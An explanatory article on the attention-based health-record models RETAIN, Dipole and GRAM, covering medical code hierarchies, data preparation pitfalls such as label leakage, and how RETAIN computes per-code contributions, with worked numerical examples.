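# Interpretable attention models for health records: RETAIN, Dipole, GRAM and their use of code hierarchies

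## Medical codes, code hierarchies and attention

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital, clinic or insurer keeps on a patient over the years. It holds demographic details, diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and staff enter much of this as standard labels called medical codes. In the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), for example, 401.9 stands for unspecified essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure without a known organic cause.

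Researchers train neural networks on such codes to predict which diagnoses a patient will receive next. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues described two such networks in *RETAIN* and *GRAM* (both 2016), and Ma, You and colleagues described a third in *Dipole* (2017). All three compute attention weights, numbers that decide how much each item counts in a weighted sum. The papers present these weights as a way to interpret the model, so that a doctor who sees a high predicted risk can also see which parts of the record produced it. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights show this. GRAM adds a code hierarchy, which places each code under broader categories.

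### From a patient to a list of vectors

A visit is one contact with the health system, and the model receives it as the set of codes that staff recorded. Ma and colleagues illustrate the format with a toy dataset of three codes: diagnosis 250 (diabetes mellitus), diagnosis 254 (diseases of the thymus gland) and procedure 11720 (debriding up to five nails). A visit with both diagnoses and no procedure becomes the vector (1, 1, 0), with a one for each code present and a zero for each code absent. A patient's record is a list of these vectors in chronological order.

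Real vectors are much longer and contain almost all zeros. The Sutter Health data used for GRAM, from a Californian health system, contain 10,437 distinct ICD-9 codes, and the average visit has about two of them.

The Dipole paper gives an example of such a record. The patient's first visit has codes for digestive symptoms, chest symptoms, a screening test and essential hypertension. The second has hypertension alone. The third has a disorder of fat metabolism and, unexpectedly, low blood pressure. The fourth has hypertension again, with a code for preventive measures, and the fifth has only diabetes. The model has to predict the diagnoses at the sixth visit, which are diabetes and hypertensive heart disease. A zero in a visit's vector means only that nobody recorded the code, so the patient may still have the disease. The vector for the fifth visit has a zero for hypertension, for example,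 although the patient probably still had it.

Two datasets come up repeatedly. The Sutter Health records in the RETAIN paper cover 263,683 patients and about 14.4 million visits, or some 54 per patient. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes a freely available database of over forty thousand critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Only 7,499 of the MIMIC-III patients had the two visits that GRAM's experiments required, and they averaged 2.66 visits each. A method that works on one of these datasets may have little usable data in the other.

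### ICD, CCS and SNOMED CT

American hospitals used ICD-9-CM, a clinical version of ICD-9, until ICD-10-CM replaced it on 1 October 2015. Most ICD-9-CM chapters correspond to a body system, according to the CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Clinical Modification (ICD–CM)*. The Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (2014), in *ICD-10-CM/PCS Resources*, counts 68,069 diagnosis codes in ICD-10-CM and 14,025 in ICD-9-CM.

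The broader categories above a code are its ancestors. To find those of 401.9, one drops the last digit to reach category 401, essential hypertension. Above it Coding Ahead's *Hypertensive Disease (401-405)* shows the block for hypertensive disease and then the chapter for the whole circulatory system, 390 to 459. The same condition has a similar path in two other classifications:

| Level | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10 | Multi-level CCS |
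|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest | Diseases of the circulatory system (390–459) | Diseases of the circulatory system (I00–I99) | 7 Diseases of the circulatory system |
| Middle | Hypertensive disease (401–405) | Hypertensive diseases (I10–I15) | 7.1 Hypertension |
| Narrow | Essential hypertension (401) | Essential (primary) hypertension (I10) | 7.1.1 Essential hypertension |
| Code | 401.9 | I10 itself | ICD-9 code 401.9 |

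ICD-10 has more codes than ICD-9 overall but is less detailed for essential hypertension. In ICD-9, the digit after the point separates malignant hypertension (401.0) from benign (401.1) and from cases where the record specifies neither (401.9), according to CDC's *VII. Diseases of the Circulatory System*. NHS's *Chapter IX Diseases of the circulatory system* puts both the benign and malignant forms under I10. A model that had learned from the difference between 401.0 and 401.1 could not use that difference in records coded with I10.

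The Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) groups thousands of ICD codes into a manageable number of categories. Its single-level version has 285 mutually exclusive diagnosis categories, according to the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project's *DXMCCSn*, though the RETAIN and GRAM papers both report 283. Some categories are homogeneous, such as tuberculosis, while others group miscellaneous conditions, such as "Other Bacterial Infections". The multi-level version arranges the categories in a hierarchy with four levels for diagnoses. The US National Library of Medicine says CCS is used to analyze costs, usage and outcomes, so diseases that it places side by side may not be as similar as a model that relies on it assumes.

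In ICD-9 and CCS, each category has one parent. SNOMED CT, a much richer clinical vocabulary, allows several, so more than one path can lead from a concept to the top. This structure is called a *polyhierarchy*. For example, Health Data Gateway, a British catalogue of health data, lists "Hypertensive disorder, systemic arterial" as the parent of essential hypertension. That concept has two parents, one for disorders of the cardiovascular system and one for findings of cardiovascular measurement, and the first of these also has two parents. SNOMED CT also contains other kinds of links, such as those between a disease and its cause or treatment. GRAM uses only the parent-child links of a hierarchy, on the assumption that neighbouring concepts tend to occur in similar patients.

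### Embeddings, recurrent networks and attention

In a vector with ten thousand places, nearly all of them zero, 401.0 is as far from 401.1 as it is from the code for a broken wrist. To address this defect, neural networks give each code an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers (128 of them in the final RETAIN model for heart failure). The numbers start out random or nearly so, and training adjusts them to improve the prediction. Codes with similar consequences can end up with similar embeddings if the data contain enough examples of each. Each visit also gets an embedding, which in RETAIN is the sum of the embeddings of its codes. If diabetes had the embedding (1, 3) and a thymus disease (0, −1), a visit with both would have (1, 2). Dipole and GRAM apply one more mathematical function to the sum.

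A recurrent neural network takes the order of visits into account by processing them one at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new visit. After the last visit, a final layer turns the state into a prediction. This works well, but after fifty visits the hidden state depends on all fifty, and there is no simple way to tell how much the twelfth one mattered. The influence of early visits also tends to fade in long sequences.

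Attention came to health records from machine translation. A translation network that squeezes a whole sentence into one vector loses detail, so researchers let the network compute, for each word of the translation, a fresh weighted sum over all the words of the original. With patients, visits take the place of words. A small trained component gives each visit a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

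$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of visit $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its attention weight. Take three visits with scores 0, 1 and 2. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 1, 2.718 and 7.389, with a total of 11.107, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Suppose the embeddings of the three visits are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 6). The weighted sum is then

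$$0.090\,(4,0) + 0.245\,(2,2) + 0.665\,(0,6) \approx (0.85,\ 4.48)$$

and the network makes its prediction from this pair of numbers. The third visit has the largest weight and, in this case, also supplies most of the result.

Softmax weights add up to one across a patient's visits, so each weight is relative to the others. If a patient has only one visit, that visit gets a weight of 1, even if it is uninformative. The weights are also never negative, so a large weight doesn't show whether the visit raised or lowered the predicted risk.

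### What the three models were for

Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN to combine the interpretability of logistic regression, which ignores the order of events, with the accuracy of recurrent networks, which are hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues thought that RETAIN left two problems open. Recurrent networks lose accuracy on long records, and RETAIN scores each visit without comparing it directly with the other visits. Dipole therefore processes the record in both directions and, in two of its three versions, computes the weight of an earlier visit from both that visit and the current one. GRAM was designed for codes that appear rarely in the training data. Choi and colleagues had earlier found a recurrent network ineffective at predicting rare conditions such as leukodystrophy because the training data held too few cases. GRAM builds the embedding of each code as a weighted sum over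 the code itself and the categories above it, so a rare code can use information from broader categories. GRAM's attention weights apply to levels of the code hierarchy, while Dipole's apply to visits. RETAIN has one set of weights for visits and another for the individual numbers in each visit's embedding.

### Two prediction tasks and how to score them

In the first task, the model predicts the onset of a single disease, once, at the end of the record. RETAIN predicted heart failure, using data from 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. It used the codes from the 18 months before the date of diagnosis, or before the matching date for patients without heart failure. The second task is to predict, after every visit, all the diagnoses of the next one, usually as broad categories instead of exact codes.

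In the RETAIN paper, two models that used only counts of codes did clearly worse than a recurrent network at predicting heart failure. The gap was smaller for next-visit diagnoses, where one of the count-based models roughly equalled one of the attention models. Choi and colleagues inferred that the next visit depends more on how often diseases have occurred than on their order. This makes sense, since chronic diseases recur across visits. An explanation that cites an earlier occurrence of the same disease is therefore not very informative on this task.

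The usual measure for predicting a single disease is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two patients who developed heart failure received predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who did not received 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The model orders five correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

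For next-visit diagnoses, the papers score the model's $k$ highest-ranked guesses but count hits differently. For example, a visit might have eight diagnoses, four of which are among the model's top five guesses.

- Dipole's accuracy@k divides the hits by $k$ or by the number of true codes, whichever is smaller: 4/5, or 0.8.
- The RETAIN paper uses Recall@k, which always divides by the number of true codes: 4/8, or 0.5.
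- GRAM's accuracy@k treats each true diagnosis as a separate trial, a 1 if it is among the top $k$ and a 0 if not. This visit yields four ones and four zeros, and the paper then reports results separately for rare and common diagnoses.

The same predictions thus score 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the paper. Under the second and third definitions, even a perfect model could score at most 5/8 on this visit. That ceiling is presumably part of why Choi and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for GRAM on the Sutter data but to 20 on MIMIC-III, where the average visit has 13 codes. Dipole's targets also include procedures, which the other two papers leave out. Because of these differences, the headline accuracies of the three models are not directly comparable.

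### Three standards for an explanation

Three separate standards apply to the explanation, which none of these measures assesses. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is whether it helps clinicians make better decisions.

The weighted sum above shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the three visits belong to a patient with a high predicted risk of heart failure. A doctor treated a skin complaint at the first two visits, and a cardiologist recorded heart valve disease at the third. The attention weights are still 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so the explanation on the screen highlights the valve disease, which any cardiologist would find plausible. But now suppose the embedding of the third visit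 is (0, 0) instead of (0, 6). The sum becomes (0.85, 0.49), all of it from the two skin visits. The explanation is not faithful, because the valve disease affected the sum only by reducing the weights of the other visits. An embedding of exactly zero is an extreme case, but a small one has the same effect to a lesser degree.

A faithful explanation of that prediction would point to the skin complaint and would look absurd. It would also be the more useful of the two explanations for anyone checking the model, because it would show that the model has learned something strange.

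The RETAIN paper describes a similar case with a real patient. Choi and colleagues chose a heart failure patient from the test set who had a series of skin problems, followed by an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis. By their calculation, the skin codes contributed little to the prediction, "as expected", and the recent heart codes contributed much more. This is evidence from a single patient that the explanations are plausible. Testing whether they are useful would require giving them to clinicians and seeing whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

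## Turning a patient record into codes a model can read

Before training, the developer chooses which codes the model receives, how detailed they are, how much of the record to include and what counts as having the disease. The model's explanations can refer only to the information kept after these choices. All three models also rely on a code hierarchy at this stage, but only the GRAM paper presents the hierarchy as part of its method.

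### What the models receive and predict

For RETAIN, Choi and colleagues took codes from visit records, drug and procedure orders, and problem lists, which are doctors' running lists of a patient's conditions. They then replaced each code with a broader group, which reduced about 14,000 ICD-9 diagnosis codes to 283 CCS groups, about 151,000 drug codes to 96 groups, and about 9,000 procedure codes to 238. Only 94 of the drug groups appear in their summary of the data, so RETAIN has 615 possible inputs instead of about 174,000.

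Dipole's diagnosis inputs and prediction targets both use groupings made by the experts who designed ICD-9, although Ma and colleagues say that it works "without depending on any expert medical knowledge" and left GRAM out of their comparison because GRAM uses outside knowledge. The inputs are about a thousand broad ICD-9 codes, such as 250 for diabetes, with no digits after the point. The targets are broader still, with 183 diagnosis categories in one dataset and 185 in the other.

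These categories can be very broad. In the paper's example, diabetes (250) and diseases of the thymus gland (254) share the category "Diseases of other endocrine glands", so a model that predicts thymus disease for a patient who turns out to have diabetes gets full credit. This also makes Dipole's prediction for its example patient less impressive. The sixth visit had diabetes and hypertensive heart disease (402), which is in the same ICD-9 block as essential hypertension (401). If Dipole's categories are these blocks, as the thymus example suggests, both correct categories were already on the patient's record, and repeating old categories would have been enough to predict them.

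GRAM takes detailed codes as input but predicts CCS groups for the next visit. Choi and colleagues grouped the targets to speed up training and improve performance, and they judged the groups detailed enough.

| | RETAIN | Dipole | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis inputs | 283 CCS groups | 984 or 1,021 broad ICD-9 codes | 4,893 to 10,437 detailed ICD-9 codes |
| Other inputs | 94 drug groups, 238 procedure groups | 6,415 or 7,501 procedure codes | None |
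| Next-visit diagnoses to predict | 283 CCS groups | 183 or 185 ICD-9 categories | 283 CCS groups |

RETAIN and Dipole also treat time differently. RETAIN keeps the visits in its 18-month window separate. For Dipole, Ma and colleagues used insurance claims and merged all of a patient's visits in the same week. If a patient sees a family doctor on Monday and enters hospital on Thursday, Dipole receives a single visit, and no one can tell from a large attention weight on it which of the two mattered.

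### Deciding who has heart failure

The RETAIN paper lists 25 ICD-9 codes that count as heart failure. A patient becomes a case only if such codes appear at three or more visits within 12 months, and the earliest of those visits gives the date of diagnosis. Each case has up to ten controls of similar age, sex and location, none of whom had met these criteria by 182 days after that date. Requiring three visits helps exclude patients whose doctor merely suspected heart failure once, but it also means a control may have one or two heart failure codes.

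The rule can let an earlier heart failure code into the data used to predict heart failure. If more than 12 months separate the first heart failure code from the second, the count starts again at the second. Take a patient with heart failure codes in January 2010 and then in March, June and September 2011. The date of diagnosis is March 2011, and the 18 months before it include January 2010. The model therefore receives the January code as input, and the paper describes no step that removes it. Probably few patients fit this pattern, but anyone who reuses the rule should check for them.

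### What grouping gains and loses

Grouping gives the model more examples of each input, since one CCS group replaces about 49 ICD-9 codes on average. Many codes are rare in the Sutter data used for GRAM. For one of their comparison models, Choi and colleagues replaced every code that occurred fewer than 100 times with its parent category, which reduced 10,437 inputs to 4,408. So at least 6,029 codes, more than half, occurred fewer than 100 times in almost 14 million visits. In the same paper, a recurrent network predicted most next-visit diagnoses better from grouped codes than from detailed ones.

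Grouping also shrinks the model. With 128 numbers per embedding, RETAIN would have to learn about 22 million numbers to represent 174,000 codes, using data from fewer than 33,000 patients. Representing 615 groups takes only 78,720 numbers.

Grouping codes limits how specific an explanation can be. One of the inputs that raised the predicted risk of RETAIN's example patient was "cardiac dysrhythmia", which is CCS group 106. In an early version of these groups, published by the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research as *Clinical Classifications for Health Policy Research, Version 2*, group 106 includes atrial fibrillation (427.31), premature beats (427.61) and palpitations (785.1). Atrial fibrillation can cause strokes, and doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for it. Premature beats are usually harmless, and palpitations are a symptom that can occur without a rhythm disorder. RETAIN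 receives the same input for all three, so a doctor who reads the explanation has to open the chart to find out which one the patient had.

The name of a group can mislead as well. The AHCPR list puts code 250.02 under "Diabetes mellitus with complications", but the code's ICD-9 title describes uncontrolled diabetes without mention of complication. An explanation that names the group would report complications that nobody recorded. AHCPR made the groups for hospital statistics, where a few oddly placed codes do little harm.

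Some placements are plain errors. The Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP), which maintains CCS, reports in *ICD Code Corrections Made to the Single-Level CCS* that from 2002 to 2010 the software filed sepsis of newborns under "Other perinatal conditions" instead of septicemia. This misplaced about 114,225 cases in a national sample for 2009 alone. RETAIN's patients were adults, so this error would not have affected them.

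File formats also cause errors. According to *DXn*, HCUP's data files store ICD-9 codes without the decimal point, so 482.0 becomes "4820". These codes have to stay as text, because a program that reads "0389", the code for unspecified septicemia, as a number drops the leading zero, and the result looks like category 389, hearing loss.

### How well codes match the illness

Hospitals use diagnosis codes largely to get paid. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide from 2025, lists the consequences. Coders leave out some conditions and overstate others, and some codes stand for a disease the doctor was only considering. Codes for an emergency visit may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in, while codes for an inpatient stay may also cover chronic diseases unrelated to it.

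In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) measured how often diagnosis codes miss conditions that patients have. They compared codes with test results for seven conditions that a blood test can establish, such as anemia and hyperkalemia (too much potassium in the blood). The data covered about 244,000 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto and to Stanford's hospitals for children and adults. The codes' average sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition who had the code) was only 0.203, and their average specificity (the share of patients without the condition who lacked the code) was 0.984.

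Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. With these averages, about 20 of the 100 have the code and 80 do not. About 14 of the other 900 also have the code. So even with a specificity of 98%, about 14 of the 34 patients with the code do not have the condition.

The gaps also differ between hospitals. Using the same threshold for mild hyperkalemia, Guo and colleagues found it in 5.7% of admissions in Toronto and 7.5% at Stanford's children's hospital. The corresponding code appeared in 0.1% and 1.4% of admissions, respectively. A model trained at Stanford that relied on this code would rarely receive it in Toronto, although blood tests showed fairly similar rates of mild hyperkalemia at the two hospitals.

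Doctors may not think a mildly abnormal blood test is worth coding, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the coding of serious chronic disease. The evidence on heart failure is better but uneven. *A diagnostic accuracy study validating cardiovascular ICD-9-CM codes in healthcare administrative databases* summarizes three reviews. One covered 25 studies and found sensitivities from 29% to 89%. Another, *Validity of Heart Failure Diagnoses in Administrative Databases* (McCormick, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014), found a specificity of at least 95% in every study. Sensitivity was lower, at 69% or more in at least half of the studies, and the reviewers considered such databases less than optimal for finding cases.

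The accuracy of diagnosis codes depends partly on how detailed they are. *Derivation and validation of a computable phenotype for acute decompensated heart failure* compared ICD-9 codes with manual review in three groups of hospital patients. Codes for acute heart failure had a sensitivity of 42% to 53%. Using all heart failure codes raised sensitivity to 95.5% to 97.5% but lowered specificity from 96–99% to 79–91%. When patients had acute heart failure, coders usually recorded the heart failure but often not that it was acute. This is a good reason to group codes, since the finer distinction was already unreliable.

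A code can also name a disease the patient has but that didn't cause the admission. *Identification of heart failure hospitalization from NHS Digital data* examined English hospital admissions with heart failure as the first diagnosis. Experts decided that 33 of these patients had not come in because of heart failure. Most of them (26) had come for a planned procedure, usually to have a cardiac device fitted or revised. A model trained on such labels to predict heart failure admissions would partly learn to predict planned procedures.

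If nobody codes a patient's kidney disease, an explanation of the model's prediction can't include it. The model may still detect the disease indirectly, from a drug or procedure that usually goes with it, and a faithful explanation will list that drug or procedure instead of the disease.

### The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10

All three papers used ICD-9 diagnosis codes. American data that run past 1 October 2015 contain both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. Without a conversion, a patient with long-standing hypertension has the code 401.9 at every visit before that date and I10 from then on. The network treats these as unrelated inputs with separate embeddings, as if one disease had ended and another had begun. An explanation might then give a recent I10 a large contribution merely because it is new. A developer can find the problem by comparing how often each input occurs before and after the change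 and looking for sudden jumps.

Recent studies of MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, handle the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in different ways. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) translates all ICD-10 codes back into ICD-9 with official conversion tables, which loses ICD-10's extra detail. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (2026) keeps only admissions with at least one ICD-10 diagnosis, which avoids most of the translation but discards years of data. *LLM4EHR* (2026) rebuilds the 25 disease labels of an older MIMIC-III benchmark using the successor to CCS.

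HCUP's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* describes this successor, which sorts more than 70,000 codes into over 530 categories. Unlike CCS, it can place a code in several categories, because some ICD-10 codes record more than one condition. One code can therefore switch on two inputs, and RETAIN would compute a separate contribution for each. Counting each category as a separate diagnosis would then count some diagnoses twice. The mapping also needs regular updates. The version HCUP released in November 2025 covers codes only through September 2026.

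Coding habits can change even when the version of the coding system doesn't. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks of delirium and sepsis drifted away from observed risks over time. The labels for both conditions came from discharge codes, and the researchers suspected that these labels caused the drift, since a model for kidney injury used labels from laboratory values instead. They did not test this.

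### Codes that arrive too late

The most serious mistake, called label leakage, is to give the model codes that did not exist at the time of the prediction. Coders finalize the diagnoses of a hospital stay only after the patient has left or died. If a model uses those codes to predict death during the same stay, its accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would predict death for patients still in the hospital.

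Ramadan and colleagues measured how much hindsight in diagnosis codes improves predictions of death. They trained three standard models on 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death, using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. The models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used much more of the record. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, an encounter for palliative care and brain death, the last of which already records the outcome.

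The practice is common. Ramadan and colleagues screened 100 highly cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 used diagnosis codes as inputs despite warnings against it in both databases' documentation. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that research on private data is no better, but they could not check.

An implausibly high AUC is one sign of a leak. An explanation can also expose one, since a developer who finds brain death at the top of the list of important codes will know what went wrong. Other leaks are harder to spot. In one of the three models, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians take the time to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code is a sign of a low risk of death. A reader who didn't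 know this might mistake the code's importance for a medical finding.

RETAIN, Dipole and GRAM are less exposed to leakage because they predict later visits from earlier ones. The risk increases if someone adapts them to predict an outcome of the current stay. Leakage can also occur when there is a gap in time between the record and the outcome. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, raised the problem for a model that predicted new cases of hypertension over the following year. For example, a prescription for blood pressure tablets can reveal a diagnosis that no one has coded yet.

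Some hospital data include a flag for diagnoses that were present on admission, but coders add it after they have assigned the codes, so it was not available at the time either. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time at which the record system stored each item. Where that time is missing, as it is for MIMIC's diagnosis codes, a developer can use only codes from earlier admissions, and only if nobody later revised them in a dispute with an insurer.

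Several studies take similar precautions. *TWICE* (2026), which forecasts the course of intensive care patients, places each stay's diagnoses at discharge, so no earlier prediction can use them. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) leaves diagnosis codes out of a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its audit also found a leak in the previous version of the model, which had received the total length of the stay, a figure unknown until the stay ends. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) notes that orders for comfort care and the withdrawal of treatment can reveal the outcome near the end of a stay.

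Some timing errors have little effect on a model's performance. In the data for *TWICE*, about 10% of clinical notes had timestamps earlier than their actual creation. Correcting these timestamps changed the average AUC of a simpler comparison model only from 0.8444 to 0.8434.

Labels can also come from the wrong time. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) traced the labels of a benchmark that combines chest X-rays with health records. The benchmark's creators had searched for keywords in the titles of ICD codes from a single admission per patient, so only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, and 32.0% had labels from a later one. The search also counted family history, screening and vaccination as disease, and "lung cancer" matched a malignant tumor of any organ. Applying the same search to each X-ray's own admission changed at least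 one label for 36.8% of the X-rays.

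## Computing the contribution of each code with RETAIN

RETAIN (Reverse Time Attention) predicts a risk from the prepared codes and breaks that risk down by code. In a standard attention model, a recurrent network first encodes the visits, and the attention weights then combine its hidden states. Each hidden state also contains information from earlier visits, so a large weight on the fifth visit may reflect something that happened at the second. Choi and colleagues instead used recurrent networks only to compute the weights, which RETAIN applies to plain sums of code embeddings. Simple arithmetic can then separate the contribution of each code.

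### The five steps

Take a patient with $T$ visits, and let $\mathbf{x}_j$ be the vector of zeros and ones for visit $j$. The first step embeds each visit:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{W}_{emb}\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

Each column of the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{emb}$ is the embedding of one code, so this multiplication adds up the embeddings of the codes at the visit.

The second step computes one weight per visit. A recurrent network starts at the last visit and works back to the first, producing a hidden state $\mathbf{g}_j$ for each. A linear function turns each state into an attention score $e_j$, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

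$$e_j = \mathbf{w}_\alpha^\top \mathbf{g}_j + b_\alpha, \qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T) = \text{softmax}(e_1,\dots,e_T)$$

In the third step, another recurrent network, which also runs backward and has its own hidden states $\mathbf{h}_j$, gives each visit a whole vector of weights:

$$\boldsymbol{\beta}_j = \tanh(\mathbf{W}_\beta \mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{b}_\beta)$$

This vector has one number for each dimension of the embedding, so 128 in the heart failure model. The tanh function keeps them between −1 and 1. Unlike the visit weights, they can be negative, so the same code can raise the predicted risk at one visit and lower it at another.

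The fourth step is the weighted sum, where $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors place by place:

$$\mathbf{c} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j\, \boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{v}_j$$

The last step makes the prediction. For a single disease such as heart failure, a vector of output weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$, called the bias, turn the sum into a risk score $s$, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

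$$s = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

To predict the diagnoses of the next visit, RETAIN computes one such score for each diagnosis and applies softmax to the scores. It also computes new weights after every visit, which slows training on this task.

### Why the networks run backward

RETAIN computes the visit weights with a network that runs backward from the current visit, so the attention score of an old visit can depend on everything that came after it. Chest pain two years ago might deserve little weight if the next visit recorded a broken rib, and a lot if it recorded valve disease. If the network ran forward, its state at the first visit would depend on that visit alone, and the visit's score would be the same whether the model made its prediction after two visits or after twenty.

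Choi and colleagues give a second, numerical reason for processing visits in reverse order. Recent visits often deserve more weight than old ones, so a forward network would have to produce larger and larger scores as the record went on, which they considered unstable for long records. They also compare the reverse order to the way a doctor works from the present into the past. This comparison motivates the design, but they did not test it in their experiments.

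RETAIN includes a comparison meant to confirm the value of processing visits in reverse order. A model whose visit weights came from a backward recurrent network reached an AUC of 0.8717 for heart failure, against 0.8624 for a model whose weights came from a network without recurrence. The small gain may have nothing to do with running backward, because the models also differ in the kind of network and no model in the comparison used a forward recurrent network to compute the weights.

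The backward order also limits how RETAIN uses a patient's history. Both networks start at the latest visit, so their states there depend only on that visit's codes, and the vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}_T$ does not depend on earlier visits. Earlier visits can affect the latest visit's contributions only through the softmax, which scales the contributions of all its codes by the same factor. For example, if a patient has dysrhythmia and valve disease at the last visit, ten years of hypertension cannot change their relative contributions.

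### Deriving the contribution

To find out how much each code adds to the risk score, substitute the weighted sum into the last step, and then replace each visit's embedding by the sum of its codes' embeddings. Writing $\mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]$ for the embedding of code $k$ and $x_{j,k}$ for its entry at visit $j$, the score becomes

$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_{k} \underbrace{\alpha_j\, \mathbf{w}^\top\!\left(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}}_{\text{contribution of code } k \text{ at visit } j}$$

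The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the score. For a code that is present, $x_{j,k}$ is 1, so it can be left out of the product. If the input were a measurement such as blood pressure, we would have to multiply by its value.

A code's contribution is a change in log-odds, as in logistic regression, so adding 0.69 to the score doubles the odds of the disease. Logistic regression uses the same coefficient for a code in all patients, but RETAIN computes a new one for each code at each visit of each patient.

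The derivation works only because the first step, which computes the visit embeddings, is linear. Choi and colleagues suggest that a more complex network could produce these embeddings, but then a visit's embedding would not be a sum over its codes and the formula would no longer hold.

An absent code contributes zero because $x_{j,k}$ is zero, but doctors often find an absence informative. A 75-year-old patient with no heart codes in 18 months is probably at lower risk for that reason, and RETAIN's explanation cannot show this.

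Contributions are also harder to interpret when the model predicts many diagnoses at once. Suppose there are only two, diabetes and hypertension, and both have a score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. A code that adds 1 to the score for diabetes and 2 to the score for hypertension contributes positively to diabetes, but the probability of diabetes falls to 0.27.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a patient has two visits and each embedding has two numbers. The first visit has a code for a skin disorder, and the second has codes for dysrhythmia and heart valve disease. The output weights are (0.5, 1) and the bias is −2.

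| Code | Visit | Embedding | $\alpha$ | $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| Dysrhythmia | 2 | (0, 2) | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.44 |
| Valve disease | 2 | (1, 1) | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.92 |

For valve disease, multiplying the embedding by $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ element by element gives (0.5, 0.9). Applying the output weights gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.15, and multiplying by the visit weight of 0.8 gives a contribution of 0.92. The three contributions add up to 2.40. Adding the bias gives a risk score of 0.40, or a probability of 0.60.

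Dysrhythmia has the largest contribution. Removing it while keeping all the weights fixed lowers the score by 1.44 to −1.04 and the probability to 0.26. Choi and colleagues define the contribution this way, with $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ fixed "as the attention of doctors".

But deleting dysrhythmia and running the model again would also change the weights, because both recurrent networks take the codes as input. Suppose the second visit's weight falls so that the visit weights become (0.5, 0.5), while $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ stays the same. The skin disorder now contributes 0.10 and valve disease 0.575. The score is −1.325 and the probability is 0.21.

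Deleting dysrhythmia lowered the score by 1.725. The formula attributes 1.44 of this to dysrhythmia, and the remaining 0.285 comes from the change in the weights of the other two codes. The formula correctly describes how the model added up this patient's score, but it does not show what the model would predict without the code, which is how many readers would interpret it. Finding that prediction requires rerunning the model. In a real model, the contribution from the formula and the change in score from a rerun could differ by more than they do here, or even have opposite signs.

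### Why the visit weight alone can mislead

The visits with the largest visit weight $\alpha$ are not necessarily the most influential, because the model multiplies $\alpha$ by $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and many different pairs have the same product. Choi and colleagues describe finding the influential visits as "straightforward" and choose those with the largest $\alpha$, which is wrong in general.

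Suppose the visit weights $\alpha$ are 0.2 at the first visit and 0.8 at the second, and every number in $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is 0.8 at the first visit and 0.2 at the second. The products are 0.16 at both visits. They are also 0.16 if both visit weights are 0.5 and every number in $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is 0.32 at both visits. The contributions and the prediction are identical in the two cases, but a chart of $\alpha$ would show the second visit with four times the weight of the first in one case and the same weight in the other. Because both versions make the same prediction, nothing in the training favors either, and two training runs on the same data could end with different charts.

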